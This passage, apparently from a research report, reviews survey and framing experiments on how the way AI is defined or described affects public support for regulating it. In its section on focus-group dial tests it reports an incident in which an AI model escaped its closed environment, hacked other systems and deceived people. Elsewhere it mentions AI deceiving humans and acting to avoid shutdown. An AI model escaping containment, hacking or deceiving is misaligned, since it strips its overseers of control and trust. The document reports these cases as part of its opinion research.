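| "Artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" | Fairness of evaluating Chris's calls | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| "Artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" | Fairness of evaluating Chris's calls | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| "Artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" | Trust in the people in charge of the police | 0.25 | about 0.12 |
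| "AI" and "robots" | Need for careful management | 0.09 | about 0.11 |

The interval for careful management extends to about 0.23 standard deviations, so it rules out an effect as large as those in the first two rows, but not one as small as the third. Zhang and Dafoe also compared two words, "robot" and "artificial intelligence", that had fairly similar effects in Langer and colleagues' call-centre experiment and didn't differ significantly there on fairness. A dull technical phrase made the clearest difference in that experiment, and nobody seems to have tried such a phrase in a question about regulation.

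Even if a word changes people's opinion of AI, it probably has a smaller effect on their support for rules. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people whose perception of risk was one standard deviation higher supported slowing AI down by 0.49 standard deviations more. If this link is entirely causal, which is a generous assumption, and calling a system "AI" instead of "an algorithm" raises perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, support for slowing AI down would rise by only about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. An experiment would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Zhang and Dafoe had about 670 per group, and Langer and colleagues had about 45, so these experiments could have missed an effect of this size.

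Such an experiment would also need a question on which people disagree. AI Impacts lists one from January 2023, when Monmouth University asked 805 Americans about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was 55% and opposition 41%, so a different word could move support up or down. With about 3,200 respondents, a pollster could ask half about "AI" and half about "algorithms" and would probably detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Pew had more respondents than that for its question about first associations.

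## Experiments that change the definition or the story

A pollster can define AI for people before asking what they want done about it, instead of swapping one word for another. A journalist or campaigner can go further and describe what AI has done or might do. Either can produce a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by which aspect of an issue the text emphasizes.

A text can change what people think AI is ("AI finds patterns in data"), how risky they think it is ("AI may take your job"), or what they think the government should do ("companies should have to publish audits"). Many of the texts in these experiments combine all three. That makes the results hard to interpret, because people can learn that AI finds patterns in data and still want the same rules as before.

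### A pilot with five definitions

In May 2026 the FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems, published a guide to explaining AI to the public. In a pilot survey that was part of its research, 250 people first defined AI in their own words. FrameWorks found four themes in their answers: that AI mimics human intelligence, that humans create and program it, that it is a form of computation, and that it is a sentient being that acts on its own.

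The same people then rated nine statements about AI, such as that it can reason like a human and that its results are always accurate. After some unrelated questions, each person read one of five definitions of AI, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. All five described AI as processing large amounts of data to find patterns or connections. Two also mentioned something AI lacks, such as consciousness.

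After reading a definition, 21% (about 52 people) said their understanding of AI had changed. Ratings of the nine statements also moved towards the answers that FrameWorks considers correct, and it concludes that simply seeing a definition of this kind improves understanding. But nobody in the pilot rated the statements twice without reading a definition, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions a second time. People had also just read one of the statements, that AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", so agreeing with it may show only that they were paying attention.

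FrameWorks settled on two versions of its definition of AI. The core version describes AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". The longer version adds that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do".

### Three experiments and a group that read nothing

FrameWorks then ran three online survey experiments with 7,867 US adults. It says they took place between July 2022 and March 2023, but the same document gives December 2022 as the start of its testing. Each person read one of 32 short texts, chosen at random, or no text. Each group had roughly 225 people.

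FrameWorks measured the effect of each text against a control group that read nothing. This comparison can't show which part of a text mattered. One text, for example, began with the longer definition, described the people who choose the data and check the results, and ended by calling for policies to prevent harm.

| What people read | Belief measured | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|
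| Two texts about the people who build and run AI | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42 and −6.23 |
| AI "echoes" the biases of society | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 |
| AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 |
| AI "amplifies" bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99 |
| AI "amplifies" bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 |

FrameWorks labels these as percentage changes, but it scored beliefs from 0 to 100, so they are probably differences in points. One of the two decreases in the top row and the increase of 3.57 met only a looser threshold for statistical significance, which chance alone would meet one time in ten. The increase of 1.75 met neither threshold.

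These changes are small, given that the texts more or less told people the answers. After spending at least 30 seconds reading that a team of humans is behind every AI process, people should find it easy to disagree that "AI does not need human input". FrameWorks didn't check whether they still disagreed a week later.

Some of the effects may also be flukes, since 32 texts and at least five sets of questions allow 160 comparisons. FrameWorks describes no correction like the one Zhang and Dafoe used. The published effects all go in the expected direction, but FrameWorks chose them because they support its recommendations.

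### The missing results on policy

All three experiments were also meant to measure support for policies. In the first, people rated eight proposals, including drastic limits on the data companies may accumulate, two independent audits of the data used to train AI products, and a US Department of Artificial Intelligence. A later list added a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm and a federal commission to regulate AI.

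FrameWorks has published no measurement of how any of these affect support for regulation. The results in its appendix all concern how people understand AI. Its guide does connect some texts with regulation, based on interviews in which people who had read about AI and power talked about solutions such as stricter rules for the industry. A later FrameWorks publication for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), states that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation, but gives no figures.

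FrameWorks didn't publish its results on policy support, so we can't tell whether the texts changed it. It may have found no effect, found effects that varied from one text to the next, or left out results that had no bearing on its advice. Its experiments could also have missed a small effect. Since it marked a change of 3.99 points as significant and one of 3.57 as marginal, the margin of error was probably a little under 4 points. If a text raised support for a policy by 3 points, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about one time in three.

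Many of the texts also argued for rules, so even a clear effect would usually be weak evidence about definitions. The first experiment is the exception, because one group read only the core definition and another read only the longer version. Both groups then rated the same eight policies as people who had read nothing, so FrameWorks has the data to test whether defining AI changes support for regulating it. It does report that a definition alone didn't seem to be enough to make people see that AI can be biased.

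### What the definition leaves out

Finding patterns in data is a fair description of how most current AI learns, but it is less useful for explaining what AI does. A chatbot writes text, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can send emails, run programs and make purchases. People who know only the core definition might reasonably picture a tool for analyzing data, like a very large spreadsheet.

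FrameWorks recommends the definition partly because it helps correct the idea that AI is an intelligent being that threatens human survival. In its focus groups and interviews, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured when they read that AI isn't conscious.

That reassurance is weak because a system doesn't have to be conscious to escape human control. A computer virus, for example, can spread in ways its author didn't intend and can't stop. Most arguments that advanced AI is dangerous concern what a system can do and whether people can control it, and don't require it to feel anything. FrameWorks is right that humans design, train and deploy these systems, but people can lose control of what they build, so this doesn't show that the fear is a misconception.

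A definition that reassures people could also change which rules they support. People may support slowing AI down partly because they think it is risky, which would fit Bullock and colleagues' results. If so, the definition could increase support for data audits but reduce support for limits on AI that acts by itself. FrameWorks' surveys would not have detected that reduction, because none of the policies in them dealt specifically with such AI.

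FrameWorks accepts that its definition doesn't cover every technical detail, and calls it a starting point that makes it easier to explain more later. Its subject was AI's effects on society, such as biased predictions about crime or health. It also argues that people overlook the scoring systems used in public decisions, which it says cause many of the most harmful effects. By August 2026 it had added to the definition that AI uses the patterns "to make predictions or support decisions". The new wording is a much better fit for a program that scores loan applicants, but still not a good fit for an agent that carries out its own decisions.

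The starting-point defence works for a campaigner who has an hour with an audience, but less well for a pollster, whose respondents answer after reading one sentence.

### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

FrameWorks argues that once existential fears are in the background, people can focus on what they can control. That would be a good reason to play those fears down if worrying about existential risk made people worry less about immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it does, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Each person read either five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none.

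In two of the experiments, the headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. People in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about catastrophe, but people in the third and largest experiment rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

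So individuals seem able to worry about both. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that governments and funders may still be distracted even if the public isn't, because their time and money are limited. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in their second experiment, but they don't report those results in their main article.

### Why a supplied definition is also a frame

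Defining AI for respondents helps everyone answer the same question, but the definition may not be neutral, because its writer has to choose what to mention. An accurate definition can leave out the reasons someone might want regulation. For example, "a machine that burns fuel to turn its wheels" accurately describes a petrol car but gives no reason to want a speed limit.

The definitions in opinion polls involve similar choices. Quinnipiac mentioned creating text and images, which encourages people to think of chatbots. Baumann and colleagues asked people to set aside the machines in the *Terminator* films, which tells them that one kind of fear isn't relevant. Both choices are reasonable, but either could change people's answers. The main difference is that FrameWorks openly chose its definition for its effect on how people think.

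If a poll doesn't define AI, the problem remains because people rely on whatever they last read or used. A pollster can find out how much the definition matters by giving randomly chosen halves of the sample different ones, say one about finding patterns and one about acting without supervision, and publishing support for regulation in each half. Readers can stop worrying about the definition if the two figures are close, but if they are far apart, neither figure alone measures public support for regulating AI.

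### Explaining AI to people who already use it

FrameWorks finished its survey experiments in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. It interviewed 50 more people in August 2024 but didn't repeat the surveys. By early 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans used AI at least once a week, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). People who use a chatbot every week may pay less attention to a one-sentence definition because they can rely on their own experience.

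*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Trying generative AI made people more positive about it and didn't make them feel more at risk. Even so, they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test of explanations. In November 2024, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge watched either one of three videos, each about five minutes long, or no video. The first video explained how language models generate text, the second presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far the models have each of 40 mental capacities,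 from doing computations to feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine and tool videos made no detectable difference to these ratings. The companion result held up in a second study with 604 people nine months later. People who hadn't seen the companion video already gave the models very low ratings for emotional capacities, 1.6 on average, so explaining that AI has no feelings could not have lowered them much. If the same was true in 2022, most people may already have agreed with FrameWorks' sentence about consciousness.

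The machine video did make people feel more positive about language models. Those who watched it rated their feelings at 4.98, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. Explaining how AI works may therefore make people like it more, and a pollster who adds an explanation to a question on regulation could unintentionally lower support for regulation. Chen and colleagues didn't ask about regulation, so this is only a possibility.

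FrameWorks also advises campaigners not to describe AI as if it had intentions, partly so that people hold companies and institutions responsible. Evidence that this wording has that effect is limited. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose advice had put people in hospital. In one version the chatbot "made an error", while in the other the company's product generated a dangerous recommendation. On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the company's responsibility at 72 in the first version and 69 in the second, and the chatbot's at 50 and 49. An effect of wording appeared only after the analysis accounted for each student's experience with AI.

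### Stories that change support for regulation

Stories about what AI does to the world have a clearer effect on policy views than definitions do, if only because more published studies have measured it. In an early example, Bingaman and colleagues found that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box.

Brodeur and colleagues surveyed 2,142 Americans in 2025. Some read about AI saving energy and helping to monitor the environment, some read about the electricity it uses and the resulting emissions, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42. Reading about electricity use and emissions raised average support by 5.4 points, and reading about the environmental benefits lowered it by 4.2, so it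 remained well above zero in all three groups.

Neither effect is firmly established. The researchers had predicted the direction of each and used one-sided tests, in which the rise was significant (p = 0.027) but the fall wasn't (p = 0.069). In a two-sided test, which is more common, even the rise would be just short of significance.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the texts also differed in subject, with the positive one focusing on technology for energy-efficient buildings and the negative one on AI more generally. Yet the positive text made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points on the same sort of scale. The researchers take this as a sign that people group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, a story about smart heating controls could affect how people want chatbots regulated.

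*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which concerned jobs. It involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician about automation and AI, while a control group read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

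Without any statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

| Text | Change in beliefs or concerns | Change in support for government action |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, negative | −29.4 points on whether AI helps the environment | +5.4 points |
| Brodeur and colleagues, positive | +20.5 points on whether AI helps the environment | −4.2 points |
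| Battiston and colleagues, pessimistic | +12.1 percentage points mentioning job losses | +6.7 percentage points |
| Battiston and colleagues, balanced | +5.5 percentage points mentioning job losses | +4.0 percentage points |
| Battiston and colleagues, optimistic | −2.9 percentage points mentioning job losses | −2.6 percentage points |

In both studies, people's beliefs or concerns changed more than their support for government action. The difference was greatest in the environmental experiment, where support for regulation moved about a fifth as far as beliefs did. That makes sense, since AI's use of electricity is only one of many reasons to regulate it. A text can therefore change how people see AI a good deal without much changing the poll results that legislators see.

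The statements about jobs can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a proposed remedy, because each politician made both a prediction and a promise. The statements also covered automation and AI together, so some people may have been thinking only of factory robots.

The results for particular policies are less clear. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, though the effects were of borderline statistical significance. Simply reading about the subject may have made such constraints seem more worthwhile. Expressing support also took little commitment. About 43% of people said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% signed one.

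Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. Watching the video changed their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Researchers registered another experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, for June 2026, with separate measures of support for AI regulation and for redistribution.

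### A true story about an escape

The consultancy Engagious concluded nearly the opposite of what FrameWorks advises. In July and August 2026 it played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals, but not conservatives, that catastrophe was a serious possibility.

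Before the second round, the full extent of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in the script with this incident, and people stopped dismissing the catastrophic risks as scaremongering. Most hadn't heard of the incident. Many began to mention science fiction films, though the script's reference to Hollywood probably encouraged them.

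The groups became more worried after learning of something an AI system had actually done, which was a reasonable response. That makes it hard to treat fear of autonomous AI as a mistake about what AI is. The result is much weaker evidence about people's views on policy, because Engagious gives no numbers, set out to find a persuasive case for safety rules, and changed other parts of the script between rounds. In the first round, people had also supported all six proposed measures, such as government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

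People objected to government. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly. A better definition of AI would not address either objection.

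## Whether support changes with the kind of AI

If the kind of AI people picture affects which rules they support, they should want different rules for a chatbot and a police camera when asked about each specifically. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg tested something close to this by naming a use of AI and asking people to choose between ways of regulating it.

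### Workplace, policing and warfare

In December 2025, researchers surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 2,000 in each country. Everyone answered questions about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. A short text introduced each use with examples and possible benefits and risks. The workplace examples included AI replacing staff in call centres and warehouses. The policing examples were face recognition in public places, tools that predict where crime might occur, and systems that look for suspicious behaviour. The warfare examples included attack drones.

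After each introduction, people saw three pairs of proposed regulations and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways. Their purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and they would apply at either the national or the international level. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal.

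| Feature | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Government instead of technology firms | +0.6 | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| International instead of national | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The preference for safety was 12.5 points over all three uses, but this understates how people chose when they had to decide between safety and innovation. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice couldn't reveal a preference for either. In the other 57%, the share choosing safety works out at

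50% + ½ × (12.5 ÷ 0.57) ≈ 61%.

The same calculation gives between 60% and 62% for each use, so people put safety first to almost the same extent whether they had just read about call centres, face recognition or attack drones.

Their other preferences depended more on what the AI was used for. In the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and technology firms, while in policing and warfare they preferred government. They wanted international rules most for warfare. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that these differences are too large to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg think that people accept a larger role for firms in the workplace because firms run it, and want international rules for warfare because its effects cross borders. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

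These preferences also seem less settled than the one for safety. People favoured government by 4 points more when a use came second in the survey than when it came first, which is as large as the difference between policing and the workplace. The order was random, so this doesn't bias the comparison between uses, but it suggests that many people were still making up their minds. The preference for safety didn't change detectably with the order.

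### What the choices leave open

Each choice was between two proposals for the same use of AI, so the results show that people put safety first for both police cameras and office software, but not whether they want stricter rules for one than for the other. Some earlier research, summarised by Cremaschi and colleagues, suggests that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as the misuse of surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions. It also suggests that support is stronger for uses that involve public goods such as health care and education.

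"Safety" can also mean something different in each case. People had just read about job losses in the workplace case, bias and privacy in the policing case, and arms races and human responsibility in the warfare case. Someone who chose safety all three times might want policies as different as retraining for warehouse staff, a limit on face recognition and a treaty on drones.

The preference was also mild. A safety purpose raised a proposal's average rating by only 0.22 points on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Even the least popular combination, in which technology firms develop national rules to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. Few people would call that strict regulation, so some of the support for "regulating AI" in general polls may come from people who would accept almost any policy with that name.

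The way a use of AI is described can affect support more than which use it is. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, 41% of participants in a 2015 US experiment supported autonomous weapons when researchers presented them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61% when researchers presented the weapons as more effective and as protection for American soldiers.

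People may also distinguish between military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries about six such uses, ranging from helping humans make decisions to fully autonomous lethal force. The answers showed at least two patterns, and fully autonomous lethal force contributed most to the second. This suggests that people judge it partly on separate grounds, which a single question about "military AI" would miss.

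### Differences between countries and groups

The preference for safety varied much more between countries than between uses of AI. It was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. In China and India, the preference is statistically significant in the unweighted results but falls just short when the results are weighted to match the population. Lundgren and Tallberg nonetheless describe it as common to all seven countries.

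The preference for safety also varied with social position. It was 8.5 points weaker among managers and professionals with high education and high income than among people with none of these advantages, while the largest difference between two uses of AI was about 2 points. On this question, a pollster would learn more from knowing who is answering than which of the three uses they have in mind.

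Some preferences depended on both the country and the use of AI. People in Brazil and South Africa slightly preferred technology firms to government as regulators of AI in the workplace, but not in policing or warfare. For AI in warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no significant preference.

### "AI" and generative AI

Another way to test whether the kind of AI matters is to ask people the same question about AI in general and about one kind of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey that did this with 2,519 US adults in October 2025. People rated how risky AI would be on a five-point scale, and later did the same for generative AI.

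| Rating | AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Top two categories of risk, for society | 48.6% | 40.3% |
| Top two categories of risk, for the average American | 34.7% | 32.0% |
| Top two categories of risk, for you personally | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| "Not at all" or "mostly not" risky for society | 14.4% | 21.1% |

The 8.3-point gap in the first row isn't based on a fair comparison, because the answer options differed. The top two were "mostly risky" and "very risky" for AI, but "very risky" and "extremely risky" for generative AI. People who considered both technologies mostly risky could have chosen the fourth option for AI and the third for generative AI, which would have produced a gap without any difference of opinion.

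The last row is more informative because the two lowest options had the same labels in both questions. About 7 percentage points more people chose those options for generative AI than for AI. Labels at one end of a scale can affect how people use the other end, but this difference is better evidence that Americans think generative AI is somewhat less risky for society.

They also seem to think generative AI is less useful. About 34% expected it to be "not at all" or "mostly not" beneficial for society, compared with 25% for AI. People may expect generative AI to have smaller effects, both good and bad, than AI as a whole.

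The definitions could explain part of both gaps. Eom and colleagues described AI as technology that can work without human supervision and "replace humans for many tasks", and mentioned face recognition, the military and law enforcement. They described generative AI as a tool that produces "unique and original creations" such as images, text and music. The description of AI gives people several reasons to worry about society, while the description of generative AI gives them almost none. This would also fit the small difference in personal risk, since few people expect to encounter a military system themselves.

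Polls show growing concern about AI, and more people now think of chatbots when they hear the word. If people consider chatbots less risky than other AI, this change in meaning should have reduced their concern, so concern would have risen despite the change. But the Wisconsin survey is weak evidence that people see chatbots as less risky, because the descriptions and labels differed, and people may find a chatbot harmless as a writing tool but alarming when used to assess loan applications.

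### Stronger kinds of AI

People are more cautious about AI that could outperform humans. In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans whether they supported developing AI. They also asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median human at each task.

Support was lower for high-level machine intelligence than for AI (31% compared with 41%), and opposition was higher (27% compared with 22%). People who supported one tended to support the other, with a correlation of 0.61 between the two answers. Most people therefore seem to have a general attitude to AI and to be somewhat more doubtful about more capable kinds.

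Respondents had a reason to doubt high-level machine intelligence, since 34% expected its effects on humanity to be bad on balance or worse, and only 26% expected them to be good. The 34% includes 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe asked here about developing the technology, not about rules for it.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, published a more recent comparison, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025 about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. It described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI as systems that would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

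| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Almost all of the change came from people who had no clear position on expert-level AI but were cautious about superhuman AI. The share who wanted development to go ahead barely fell. The 64% includes the 30% of adults who said superhuman AI should never be developed. The rest, about a third of all adults, would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe, so campaigners for a permanent ban can't count the whole 64% as supporters.

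The survey's wording probably increased the difference. Respondents read that critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, and that superhuman AI might arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. The description also mentioned "enormous benefits", and respondents then rated a list of benefits and a list of risks. The materials were fairly balanced for a campaign group, but a respondent who had just considered human extinction as a reason to stop was likely to choose caution.

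Even so, the change was in the same direction in both surveys, though they were seven years apart and used very different questions. A poll about "AI" will therefore probably understate caution about much more capable systems, at least if most respondents picture the chatbot they already use.

### Knowledge and caution

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who understood AI better were more supportive of regulation, the opposite of what we would expect if confusion about AI were behind the demand for it. People who answered all three of their quiz questions correctly, about 23% of the sample, agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation, by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. This estimate controls for country, age, education, income and several attitudes, including how risky people thought AI was. The average for everyone was 5.28, so people who did worse on the quiz also wanted regulation.

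The quiz is a rough measure of understanding. People had to identify face recognition on a phone as AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes (convincing fake videos) as a feared consequence of AI. They took the quiz after making their choices about regulation, and the text on policing had already given face recognition as an example of AI. A correct answer may therefore show only that someone had paid attention, and people who paid less attention may also have given less definite answers about regulation.

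People who knew more wanted about the same balance between safety and innovation as people who knew less, but they more strongly preferred government to technology firms. Knowledge may therefore affect whom people trust to write the rules more than what they want the rules to achieve.

Bryson Gillette reports a larger link between knowledge of AI and caution. Among people who scored high on its test of what AI can do, 71% took the cautious position on expert-level AI, compared with 45% of people who scored low. But the test's correct answers included statements that AI can already deceive humans and take actions to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had followed the news about AI's dangers would have scored better, so part of the link comes from the choice of questions. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to a role for technology companies.

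### Surveillance as a problem for AI policy

The gap between what people picture and what they care about is widest for surveillance. Hardly anyone thinks of it first when they hear "AI", but people rank it highly when a pollster mentions it.

Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent five problems chosen at random from a list of thirteen. The list included biased hiring software, autonomous weapons, unemployment and AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Respondents rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each problem, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important), and estimated the chance that it would affect large numbers of people within ten years.

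Surveillance stood out among the thirteen problems mainly because people thought it was likely to happen. They gave it a 69% chance of affecting many Americans, the highest estimate and just ahead of the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content. The lowest estimate was 55%. Importance scores varied less, from 2.47 to 2.62 for data privacy, with surveillance at 2.56. People considered all thirteen problems important and barely distinguished between them.

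News coverage may have contributed to this. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were widely covering surveillance, data privacy, cyber attacks and digital manipulation at the time of the survey. People could have rated surveillance as likely because they had recently read about it, even if they had not connected it with AI before they were asked.

Answers again depended more on who was responding than on which problem they were asked about. About 85% of Americans older than 73 considered each problem very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. This pattern could arise if people feel that new technology in general needs watching, whichever technology a question describes.

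### Police cameras in 2026

In a YouGov survey of 20,000 people for *The Washington Post*, 46% opposed police use of cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars, and fewer supported it, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026).

Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey about Flock cameras, a widely used brand. Registered voters opposed police departments using them by 23 points, with 17% unsure, which implies about 53% against and 30% in favour. Majorities of both parties were concerned (66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans). News stories had recently described officers misusing the cameras and a search for a woman who had travelled for an abortion.

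Whether these cameras count as AI depends on the definition. A plate reader turns a picture into text, as an office scanner does, so it may well be subject to the AI effect, in which people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes routine.

The concerns people expressed were about how information is collected and used, more than AI itself. When Navigator Research asked for their top three concerns from a list of eight, 33% chose the collection of information about people not suspected of any crime, 33% chose collection without consent, and 32% chose the government's ability to track where people go every day. Others worried about hackers, stalkers or the sharing of data with immigration officers. Cameras whose software followed fixed rules instead of learning from data would raise the same concerns.

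This suggests people see plate readers mainly as a matter of privacy and police power. But respondents could choose only from the concerns on the list, so their answers partly reflect how the pollster saw the issue.

Face recognition seems to raise both these worries and worries about the technology itself. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns about live face recognition, which the police were testing at stations and shopping centres. They worried about privacy and surveillance, but also about errors and racial bias. Errors and bias depend on how well the software matches faces, and bias is a common argument for regulating AI. People may therefore object to face recognition for reasons that experts would call AI problems, without using the word "AI" themselves.

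Official language can also separate facial recognition from AI. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), from Britain's Home Office, discusses the rules for police use of the technology. Its title presents facial recognition as one of several biometric tools, which identify people by their bodies. A Londoner who wants strict limits on facial recognition cameras could support that framework and have no opinion on "AI regulation".

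No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people whether a police camera is AI and then how they want it regulated. A wording experiment could fill the gap by asking half of respondents about "licence-plate cameras" and half about "AI licence-plate cameras", with the same description of what the cameras do. Adding "AI" might well change the answers, since Americans trusted the police less when a question mentioned that the police used AI.

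### Whether to use the cameras, and on what terms

News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,400 people that found residents split on whether the police should use plate readers. More people agreed on limits, with 66% wanting the police to delete all the data after six months and only 23% opposed. Many people who like the plate readers must therefore want a time limit on the records.

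Some people who dislike plate-reading cameras still want to keep them. In the poll reported in Police1's *Survey* (2026), 54% opposed the use of plate readers overall, but nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. These shares total well over 100%, so more than one person in ten must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, since someone can think the police should never have bought the cameras and still see little point in scrapping them. Many respondents also said that further safeguards would increase their support.

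In another poll, reported by The Highland County Press in *Poll*, most registered voters wanted police to use the cameras only for serious crimes or emergencies, or with limits that protect privacy. These limits are much more specific than anything in a general question about regulating AI.

### General preferences and specific ones

These differences allow an estimate of how much confusion over what "AI" means could distort a poll. The last column below repeats the earlier calculation for chatbots and loan-scoring programs, assuming that 25% of the public switches from one picture of AI to the other.

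| What people judged | Kinds of AI compared | Gap in points | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Policing and warfare | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Government or technology firms | Workplace and policing | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Caution about development | Expert-level and superhuman AI | 8 | 2.0 |
| Risk to society | AI and generative AI | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Support for development | AI and high-level machine intelligence | 10 | 2.5 |

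All of these changes are small compared with the majorities who want more regulation, and the two largest come from questions about risk and development, not rules. The answer labels may also partly explain the gap in perceived risk. Which of these kinds of AI people have in mind therefore makes little difference to the broad support for putting safety first, although that support is much weaker in China and India.

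The kind of AI people have in mind matters more for the content of a law. People's views on who should write the rules, whether the rules should be international, and whether a technology should be developed at all vary by use. General polls are least informative about surveillance, because few respondents are likely to be thinking of it. To learn whether voters would accept police cameras with a six-month limit on keeping the data, a legislator would have to ask about that policy specifically.

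## What legal definitions of AI cover

Most laws on AI define the term so that companies and courts don't have to work out for themselves what the law applies to. Aspen Digital's handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) traces the four main families of legal definitions to a US defence act from 2018, a 2019 recommendation by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), a US bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models. Drafters often borrow from more than one family in the same law.

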